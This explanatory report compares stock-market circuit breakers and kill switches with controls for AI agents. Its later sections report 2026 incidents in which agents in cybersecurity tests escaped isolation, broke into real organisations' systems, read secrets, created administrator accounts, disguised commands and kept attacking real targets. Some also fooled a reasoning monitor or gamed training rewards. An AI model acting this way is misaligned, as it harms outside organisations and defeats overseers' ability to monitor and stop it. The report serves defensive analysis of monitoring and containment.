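The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, did not cause a market-wide halt because the Dow was down by about 9% at its lowest point that afternoon, which was below the lowest of those triggers. Even a 10% fall would not have caused one, because the Level 1 halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the steepest part of the crash began at 2:32.

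A much smaller stop did operate at about 2:45 p.m., when software at the futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500, for five seconds after a rapid fall of 5%. Share prices rebounded within minutes. Five seconds is a long time for trading software, and the pause may have let buyers return while keeping sellers from pushing the price down further. But buyers might have returned anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause also applied only to futures, and about 14% of securities fell 10% or more from their 2:40 p.m. prices, some to one cent.

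After the crash, the exchanges adopted the current triggers of 7%, 13% and 20%, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark, and cut the shorter halts from 30 minutes to 15. The same reforms introduced the price bands on individual stocks.

### August 2015: over a thousand halts

On August 24, 2015, share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff research note whose summary Hedge Fund Alpha republished, found that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7.8% at 9:35 a.m. A 7% fall in the index triggers the market-wide breaker, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%, so the breaker did not trip.

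The index used prices from the exchange where each company is listed, and by 9:35 trading had opened in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the NYSE. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so the circuit breaker worked as designed but on out-of-date information. For example, if half of an index by value has fallen by 8% and the other half has not opened, the index shows a fall of 4%.

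The bands on single securities, by contrast, triggered 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mainly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. That is an average of more than three halts per affected product. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

These funds depend on continuous trading for their prices. If a fund's shares cost less than the shares it holds, trading firms buy the fund and sell its holdings until the prices match. When the holdings have not opened for trading, or when trading in the fund or its holdings is halted, a firm cannot value the fund or complete both halves of the trade. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, described rapid, anomalous price moves in many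 shares and exchange-traded products during the first hour of trading.

Some exchange rules also slowed the rebound in fund prices. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reported the SEC staff's finding that NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, limited how far a fund's price could move when it reopened. For example, if a fund held shares worth $40 but paused at $32, a 10% limit would let it reopen at no more than $35.20. Because that price is still far too low, buyers would push it up to the new upper band, and trading would pause again.

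SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) studied which funds had paused. Their paper, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared each fund's trading that morning with its trading in the same hour on the four previous Mondays. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely with it. A fund's size made no consistent difference.

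Gerig and Murphy deliberately counted pauses rather than measuring how far prices fell. A pause cuts a price movement short, so a researcher cannot see how far the price would have gone without it. The same problem affects every study that tries to show whether a halt helped.

The exchanges later changed how funds reopen, so that if an auction does not produce a price within its limits, the exchange waits and widens them. In March 2020, funds on exchanges that used this method were less likely to pause again soon after reopening than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet use it. The funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with narrow limits having prolonged the trouble in 2015.

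### March 2020: four market-wide halts

The current market-wide circuit breakers first halted trading at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | –8.0% | –7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | –9.6% | –9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | –12.2% | –12% |
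| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | –9.8% | –5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds on each day. All S&P 500 stocks resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Halting related markets went less smoothly. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts began. CME did not receive the data feed that carried the halt messages, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand.

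It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they appeared to have done so without causing harm. Its main evidence was that second-to-second changes in quoted prices became smaller after trading resumed. In its conclusions, the group wrote that these changes had settled near their levels of January 2020, before the turmoil. But in its discussion of the data, it reported this only for funds. For company shares, the changes settled at about the same level as on other days that turbulent spring.

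Prices are also usually most volatile just after the opening, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of it. The market would probably have calmed over the next half hour even without a halt, so comparing the minutes before and after cannot separate the effect of the halt from that ordinary pattern.

Researchers outside the group found some benefits. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that was not. The paper reports that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most. It concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The method needs a good comparison group, which is hard to find here because a market-wide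 halt stops trading in every US share at once.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, was more doubtful. MIT Sloan quotes him asking whether the market needed to pause so often "when it was going through a major fundamental shock". If investors are selling because a program has malfunctioned, a pause gives them time to notice that prices are wrong. But in March 2020 companies were worth less than they had been a month earlier, so a halt could only delay the fall.

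### Why a halt might attract prices

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published an early model of the magnet effect in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, traders who badly need to trade can spread their orders over time to limit their effect on the price, but a possible halt gives them a reason to trade earlier.

Suppose an exchange halts trading in a share for the day if its price falls by 10%, from $40 to $36. The price is now $36.80, and an investor has 10,000 shares to sell. Every 1,000 shares sold at once lowers the price by 10 cents, and the price recovers after a while. Normally the investor would sell 5,000 shares now and 5,000 in the afternoon, and the price would dip to $36.30 each time. But an investor who fears that trading will halt before the afternoon has reason to sell everything immediately. The price then drops towards $35.80, crosses $36 on the way and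 triggers a halt that the two smaller sales would have avoided.

Subrahmanyam showed that a circuit breaker could in this way make prices more variable and a halt more likely. His argument assumes that traders know where the trigger is, expect prices to reach it and would suffer from waiting. A 15-minute halt gives most investors much less reason to hurry than a closure for the rest of the day. In a two-market version of the model, traders who expect a halt in one market switch to the other, which is a reason to halt related markets together.

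*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a different model. Its investors trade continuously, partly to share risk and partly because they disagree about what shares are worth, rather than to complete a large sale. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. An optimist whose shares are falling can sell some to repay the loan while the market is open, but not during a halt, when a further fall could wipe out everything the optimist owns. Optimists must therefore sell shares to cut their borrowing before the halt, and pessimists will buy them only at a lower price.

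Suppose a share would be worth $38 if trading were certain to continue and $36 if it were about to stop. With a 10% chance of a halt, it trades at about $37.80. Then some mildly bad news lowers both values by 20 cents and brings the market closer to its trigger, raising the chance of a halt to 50%. The price falls by a dollar to $36.80, halfway between the new values of $37.80 and $35.80. The news alone would have lowered it by 20 cents, and the other 80 cents come from the higher chance of a halt. This simplifies the published model, but it shows why prices become more volatile near the trigger.

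In a model from an early draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), a circuit breaker could increase the chance of reaching its trigger, even from the start of the day. It also lowered share prices overall, because investors allowed for the possibility of being unable to trade.

The model makes it possible to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which nobody can do with a real market. But its results depend on its assumptions. In the basic version, a halt lasts until the end of the trading day, so it resembles the 20% trigger more than the 7% one. Investors are also well informed about the risk of a halt and respond to it rationally. The model leaves out traders who misread a sudden drop and would benefit from a pause to check the news. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers do better in models with more realistic traders, for example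 when some know more than others.

According to a 2023 abstract by Chen and his co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect of circuit breakers on investors' welfare depends on why investors trade. A halt harms them if it prevents them from sharing risk, but can help if it prevents irrational speculation.

Another model, in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, suggests that a halt triggered at a fixed price draws the price towards it, while a halt triggered by a set level of volatility has weaker side effects. A volatility trigger gives traders no particular price to race towards, though they could still see volatility rising and guess that a halt was near.

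### China's four-day experiment

China's experience in January 2016 is the most often cited real example of the magnet effect. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both triggers on January 4, the rule's first day, and again on January 7, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

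*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts on both days failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The details fit Subrahmanyam's argument well. After the first halt, sellers knew that a further fall of only 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

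Something similar had happened in New York in 1997, when the second trigger was about 3 percentage points below the first and would also close the market for the day. The Working Group reported a view that the narrow gap and the threat of closure may have added to the selling after the first halt. Under the current US rule, the first two triggers are 6 points apart, and only the third, 7 points further down, ends the day's trading.

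But the Chinese case does not prove that the breaker caused the falls. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data and a falling currency, and there is no way to know what would have happened on January 7 without the rule. Two days are also too few to test a general claim. The paper adds that individual investors dominate China's market, which limits how far the findings apply to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

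*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that an individual share's price, when near its daily ceiling, was drawn to it more strongly if a market-wide halt seemed likely. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percentage points of the trigger. The sample was a small group of shares that hit their ceilings during a market collapse. It is biased for this question because it leaves out prices that approached the ceiling and turned back.

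### Halts in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (2001), Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman ran nine experimental markets under three rules: a large price move closed the market, paused it, or left it open.

Because the researchers created the asset, they knew what it was worth and could measure how far prices deviated from that value. The circuit breakers changed neither the size of those errors nor traders' profits. The biggest influence on both was whether some traders had better information than others. But participants traded earlier under rules that would close the market after a large price move.

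This supports the first step of Subrahmanyam's argument but not the second. People did hurry to trade before a closure, but their hurry did not push prices further from the asset's value. The experiment establishes cause and effect more convincingly than a study of a real crash can, because the researchers changed the rule themselves. But with only nine small markets, it could easily have missed a moderate effect on prices. The participants also had no large loans to repay, so the experiment could not test the borrowing mechanism in the later model.

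### The dispute over March 2020

Some of the strongest evidence against a magnet effect comes from the four US market halts of 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, analysed trades and quotes around those halts. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, instead of rushing to trade as the magnet effect predicts. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

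The Working Group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, prices continued to fall after trading resumed, then settled at levels with no particular connection to either trigger. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger because the market had never come close to it under the current rules.

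In theory, that trigger is the most worrying because it closes the market for the day. The 7% (Level 1) halts provide little evidence about it, because an investor who doesn't sell in time has to wait only 15 minutes.

The group's reasoning about 7% is also weaker than it sounds. Price movements after a halt do not show whether traders rushed to sell before it. On March 16 the breaker triggered one second after the opening, so traders had almost no time to react to a coming halt during regular trading. The near miss on March 11 is also weak evidence. From the introduction of price bands until the group reported in March 2021, the S&P 500 fell by at least 6% on five days, and on four of them it reached 7%. Chance alone would produce a similar proportion in such a volatile market, so this does not show that the trigger pulled prices towards it. If the index is equally likely to rise or fall,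 and its standard deviation over the rest of the day is 4%, an index already down by 6% has about an 80% chance of touching 7%. With a standard deviation of 1%, the chance is about 32%.

The same problem affects evidence on the other side. The MIT Golub Center noted that prices in March 2020 fell steeply and appeared to accelerate towards the trigger. But studying only days with halts means studying only days when prices fell quickly enough to reach 7%. A fair test must also include days when the market approached the trigger and recovered, and there are very few of those. The Working Group found only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell by as much as 7% from the previous close.

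Researchers also use "magnet effect" to mean different things. Chen and his co-authors report that market data support their model, in which volatility and trading activity rise near the trigger. But according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, returns also have a "positive drift" there, meaning a higher average return. Prices swing more widely, which makes hitting the trigger more likely, but they don't fall faster on average. A study could therefore find no faster average falls and still be consistent with the model.

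This difference in definition does not resolve every conflict. The model predicts a surge of trading near the trigger, while the World Federation of Exchanges found that aggressive trading declined. Both may be right, since investors can trade heavily through patient limit orders. Otherwise, one must be wrong or apply only to certain markets or periods. The organisations that found no magnet effect have an interest in the answer, because exchanges design and operate the halts. Their data should not be dismissed for that reason, but studies by researchers without such a stake would carry more weight.

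Further market-wide halts would be slow to show whether a nearby trigger changes how people trade, because each happens on an exceptional day and affects the whole market. The price bands on single shares offer better evidence, because they cause thousands of pauses a year and their width changes abruptly at a closing price of $3. A Tier 2 share that closes at $2.99 has a 20% band the next day, while a similar share that closes at $3.01 has a 10% band. Comparing many such pairs as their prices approached a 10% fall would show whether the nearer trigger affects trading. The answer might still differ for a market-wide halt, because investors locked out of one share can raise cash by selling another, which they cannot do when the whole market is halted.

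## How AI agents have been stopped so far

Most public evidence on how people stop AI agents comes from a few incidents in 2026, described by the organisations running the agents. In each incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test acted against real computer systems outside the test. Other evidence comes from reviews that check whether published designs for trading agents built on language models include the kinds of stop that securities markets use.

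### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation without internet access, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

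The first warnings came well before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

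The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded a server that supplied the agents with software. Staff investigated on July 5 and found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day, eight days after the alert.

OpenAI had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident, and it resumed cyber tests on July 7. It had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realised that agents were communicating with one another, or understood why this mattered. Knight had responded in much the same way to its October 2011 accident.

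OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12 for reasons METR could not determine, so it is unclear how much Hugging Face's defences contributed to stopping the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

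OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through a separate alert. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, whereas Knight took 45 minutes to stop its router. Between OpenAI's alert and the start of the shutdown, the agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, and created an administrator account. An agent solved its test task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents, a week after the attack had ended.

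OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to page them within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. On July 19, meeting both time limits would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The rule will probably cause more false halts, because staff no longer need to understand a problem before they stop the run. It still depends on people responding, although OpenAI was also working on an automatic stop for cases where nobody does.

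### Incidents that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. But the earliest cases dated from April, so the halt could prevent only new ones. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

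In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, according to its later assessment. Each run in the four cases involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anyone watching would have had far longer to act than Knight's staff did, but Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

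An outside organisation acted faster in one of the tests, when a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model used credentials taken from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Removing the package was like cancelling a resting order, because it prevented further downloads but did nothing about those already completed.

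The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that month. On July 28, AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. But the agents had started acting outside their task on July 25, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It reported that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they were not allowed to do there.

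| Incident | Activity began | Noticed | By whom | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, control of a server | June 26 | June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff took the server offline and revoked credentials on July 5, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 16 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems |
| OpenAI, attack on its own systems | July 9 | July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff stopped the test runs, then cut network access and shut down the models over ten days |
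| Anthropic, four incidents | January, for the earliest | July and August | Anthropic's review of old records | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on July 23 and had resumed them by August 31 |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's security team | AISI contained the incident within about an hour and ended the tests |

In most of these cases, noticing the problem took much longer than responding to it. A faster kill switch would have made little difference at Anthropic, where nobody was looking. The exception is OpenAI's June 27 alert, which came within a day. An automatic halt at that point could have ended the activity about a week earlier.

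### Finding everything that has to stop

An exchange can stop a firm by closing its connections and cancelling every order under its identifier. OpenAI, by contrast, had to track down what its agents were running and what they had left behind. In the first hours of July 20, staff shut down six programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. At first, they also cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. Cutting off access is a broader stop than ending individual runs, and staff can do it without knowing which agents are misbehaving.

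The models themselves took longer to shut down. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. Knight had similarly missed one server out of eight. Anyone who shuts down software by hand needs a complete list of where it is running, because otherwise a report that everything is off may be wrong.

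Ending the earlier runs did not remove the danger, because on July 19 agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind. The agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but neither it nor a shutdown could make the copied code secret again.

Training is easier to undo, provided its effects have stayed inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of one model's training in February, after signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier saved version, an option a broker does not have once a trade is complete.

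After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. OpenAI thought one model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it kept many Astra workloads on hold until it had moved them to stricter security.

Anthropic restarted most of its training with new software that monitors agents in real time. A similar program now monitors its cybersecurity tests. If an agent tries to break out of the test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It works like a pre-trade control in blocking a single action, and like a kill switch in preventing any further ones.

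These conditions are stricter than the ones OpenAI applied on July 7 and those of the Phlx exchange, which required only an explanation from the firm. But a firm on Phlx had to satisfy someone else, while OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions and decided when they had met them.

People can also weaken a new control by ignoring it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Citigroup's traders had also developed a habit of dismissing their pop-up warnings.

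### Agents that stopped, or tried to

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then ended the attack itself after identifying the target as real. In July, Anthropic presented this as grounds for cautious optimism. It later reported that when researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

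Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system but never stopped. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and went on to break into outside systems. A simple way to end the task might have prevented that attack. It would not have helped with Opus 4.7, so a person or a separate program still has to be able to stop the agent.

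A separate program can also be misled. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents it had already found. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI upload, which Anthropic considered the most worrying case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

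OpenAI reported that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These tests are useful, but each company checked its monitors against attacks it had already studied, and the monitors may do worse against new ones.

METR found a related problem in OpenAI's records, where agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A trading firm can check its records against the exchange's drop copies. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a log that the agent cannot edit, kept by the system that receives its tool calls.

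### Accounts written by the companies involved

The times given for OpenAI's response come from OpenAI. METR investigated the agents' behaviour but not the company's response, and it did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. The report is fairly frank about mistakes. It includes the decision of June 27, which a company trying to protect its reputation would have had good reason to leave out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the report to show that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings.

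The reasons for the agents' behavior are less certain than the times. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to badly configured tests, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew part of that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. METR also faces some pressure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR acknowledged that it made some editing decisions partly out of concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

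As with the enforcement cases against brokers, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the companies have not published how many times they stopped an agent before it did harm.

All the incidents also took place in cybersecurity tests, where the developers had removed some safeguards and asked the agents to attack something. OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents attacked systems outside the test far less often when they ran with the instructions and software it gives to customers. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that pays invoices or answers email would need stopping, or how quickly its owner could stop it.

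### Trading agents without a separate stop

Trading agents built on language models offer a more direct comparison with the controls in earlier sections. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to the end of September 2026, keeping 185 of an initial 246 papers. Its core group is 80 systems that produce trading decisions and that researchers had tested on past data, in a simulation or in live trading.

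Only 47 of those 80 papers reported how a decision becomes an executed trade. Any stop mentioned in the other 33 is hard to judge, because a limit that the model checks while planning a trade is much weaker than one enforced at the gateway, and the reader can't tell which kind was used.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* looks for specific controls in a smaller group. Its researchers screened 127 papers, read 40 in full and kept 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two experts scored each design with a checklist. Four items cover whether the agent detects early signs of a market crash, can react quickly, limits its losses and recovers afterwards. Others cover security, such as whether the agent checks a news story against a second source.

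Twelve of the 15 designs received no credit on at least one of the four crash measures. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model's answer, which a design needed to earn full credit for reacting quickly. The models are slow. TradingAgents, one of the 15 designs, takes more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, but the researchers estimate that an agent trading daily needs to react within about 10 seconds, and a high-speed trader in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

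In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. An agent that needs four minutes per decision could have made at most four decisions in that time. A four-minute delay between decisions is especially dangerous when prices are falling, or when faster software is still carrying out the agent's last decision.

The researchers also checked the code for the seven of the 15 designs that had published it. None of the seven enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the language model. But none included code for sending real orders either, so anyone who connected one of these agents to a market would have to write that part and could add limits there. In four of the seven, the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, and in one of those four the missing component was the risk-control agent.

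The scores are less reliable than these findings. Ratings based on the papers matched ratings based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases, and in the rest they were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A language model that also scored the designs disagreed with the experts on 53% of the judgments. The researchers concluded that detailed scoring still needs human experts, but so much disagreement may also mean that the criteria are open to interpretation. Whether a program can halt without consulting the model is a simpler question and easier to answer reliably.

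The researchers also estimated the damage that the missing controls could allow. They gave three language models a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run. In a second experiment without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. An automatic halt or a firm loss limit outside the model removed both effects. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to single shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline.

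The simulation shows that such a crash is possible, but not how likely it is in a real market, where traders use different software and don't all hold the same share. The sample consists of academic designs, which may differ from commercial products. The paper cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. That figure combines two gaps, so it does not show how many banks could switch off a model.

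The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for customers' trading agents by September 2026, according to the same paper. The agents' share orders still have to pass the broker's pre-trade controls, which could stop an agent that repeated an order thousands of times. But if an agent sold all of a customer's shares because of a fake headline, the order could pass every check, since the customer owns the shares and the price and size may look normal.

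## Applying order limits and kill switches to a single AI agent

An agent that trades shares still has to go through a broker's checks to reach the market. There is usually no similar check on an agent that buys software or sends email, so the company running it has to decide which actions to block and build the controls to block them. Phil Venables, who ran information security at Goldman Sachs and later at Google Cloud, thinks high-speed trading offers a model. He said in a podcast interview, Curiouser & Curiouser's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, that banks always run independent checks alongside their trading algorithms to detect and block any algorithm that misbehaves.

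Venables points out that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and a payment system can't work that way. Since the company cannot make the model predictable, he would surround it with fixed rules that run outside it. Companies similarly limit what each employee can approve, even after training them. A fixed rule can also work without anyone first working out what went wrong, as the credit threshold in the pension fund example showed.

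Venables compared these checks to circuit breakers, which pause a whole market, but the checks he described block one firm's algorithm. He argued from experience and offered no test of the idea. He is also a partner in a firm that invests in cybersecurity companies, so he may gain if businesses buy more of these controls.

### From trading control to agent control

Most parts of the market access rule have a counterpart for an agent. The examples here use an agent that buys software for a company.

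| Trading control | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each order before it is sent | Check on each tool call | A gateway reads every payment request |
| Credit or capital threshold | Budget for spending and other actions | $5,000 of purchases and 50 outside emails a day |
| List of securities the firm may not trade | List of permitted tools | The agent can pay three suppliers and cannot delete files |
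| Broker's exclusive control of the checks | Enforcement outside the agent's own process | The agent has no access to the gateway's settings |
| Immediate report of each trade | Independent log | The payment provider sends its records straight to the company |
| Chief executive's certificate | Named responsible officer | The head of purchasing approves the limits and can stop the agent |

The gateway has to check each tool call, because a harmless instruction can lead to a harmful action much later. The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand warn about this in joint guidance on AI agents. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access when it starts a customer support agent. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on its old permissions to reach account functions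 that should require a new check each time.

A budget can include several limits. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes agents that trade on prediction markets, where a contract pays out if a particular event happens. Separate software checks every order against caps on the size of a single trade, the agent's total open positions, and its combined positions in contracts tied to the same event. The event cap catches an agent that makes many small bets on one election. The software also tracks the drawdown, which is how far the agent's funds have fallen from their peak. A fall from $10,000 to $8,500 is a drawdown of 15%. Past a set percentage, the software blocks new positions but still lets the agent close existing ones, much as in the "close only" mode that Masso suggested for hedge funds.

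The caps carry over easily to an agent that buys software, with a cap per supplier replacing the cap per event. The drawdown rule doesn't, because a software subscription has no market price to show a growing loss.

It is safer to list the tools an agent may use and refuse everything else, because nobody can name every harmful thing an agent might do with a computer. A broker, by contrast, can name the securities a customer may not trade and allow the rest. The cybersecurity agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes further limiting each permission to particular resources and periods of time. The blogger meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, separates what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. A purchasing agent might compare suppliers freely but need approval to sign a contract.

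An instruction such as "never spend more than $5,000 a day" is not a control in the sense of the market access rule, because the agent has to apply it. *Beyond Forecasting* cites earlier work in which models did not follow such instructions reliably, and keeps its limits in separate code that also records the reason for each refusal. Xia and colleagues found prototypes that use a language model to turn written policies into enforceable rules, and they point out that this makes a supposedly predictable enforcement layer less predictable. For example, one translation of "$5,000 a day on software" might include automatic renewals and another might not. A person should therefore approve the finished rule, and the gateway should then keep using that version.

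The gateway also needs information that an attacker cannot influence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes this as a new problem for language-model agents, because planted content can reach the controls through their inputs. For a payment, the gateway can avoid the problem by reading the amount from the payment request instead of the agent's description.

The cybersecurity agencies want logs that agents cannot write to, and several independent monitors that compare those logs with the agents' own reports. They would also require a person to approve any request to delete records. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions cover the log files.

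The responsible officer should be someone who knows what the agent does and has the authority to stop it. Knight's chief executive didn't understand his firm's controls correctly and had no easy way to find out about them. Annual approval is too infrequent for software that changes so often. As meelod notes, a supplier may update the underlying model, and staff tend to add one convenient connection at a time until an assistant has powers that nobody would have granted all at once. The officer could reapprove the limits whenever the model, the tools or the budget changes.

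### A $90 purchase every six seconds

Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy one month of a data service for $90. The supplier takes ten minutes to confirm an order. The agent sees no confirmation, concludes that the order failed and tries again every six seconds. The agent's gateway refuses any purchase above $500 and any purchase that would take the day's total above $5,000.

The $500 limit never blocks a purchase, since each one costs $90. It would block a mistaken order for a service costing more than $500, but the agent could spend $54,000 an hour on $90 purchases without triggering it.

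How well the daily limit works depends on what it counts. If the gateway adds each purchase to the total as soon as it approves the request, the first 55 purchases bring the total to $4,950. The gateway refuses the 56th, five and a half minutes after the first, because it would bring the total to $5,040.

If the gateway counts only confirmed purchases, the total stays at zero for ten minutes. It reaches $4,950 when the 55th purchase is confirmed. The agent sends that purchase at 5 minutes 24 seconds, and the confirmation arrives ten minutes later, at 15 minutes 24 seconds. By then the agent has sent 154 purchases, worth $13,860.

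| Control | Purchases sent | Cost | First refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | No limit | $900 a minute | Never |
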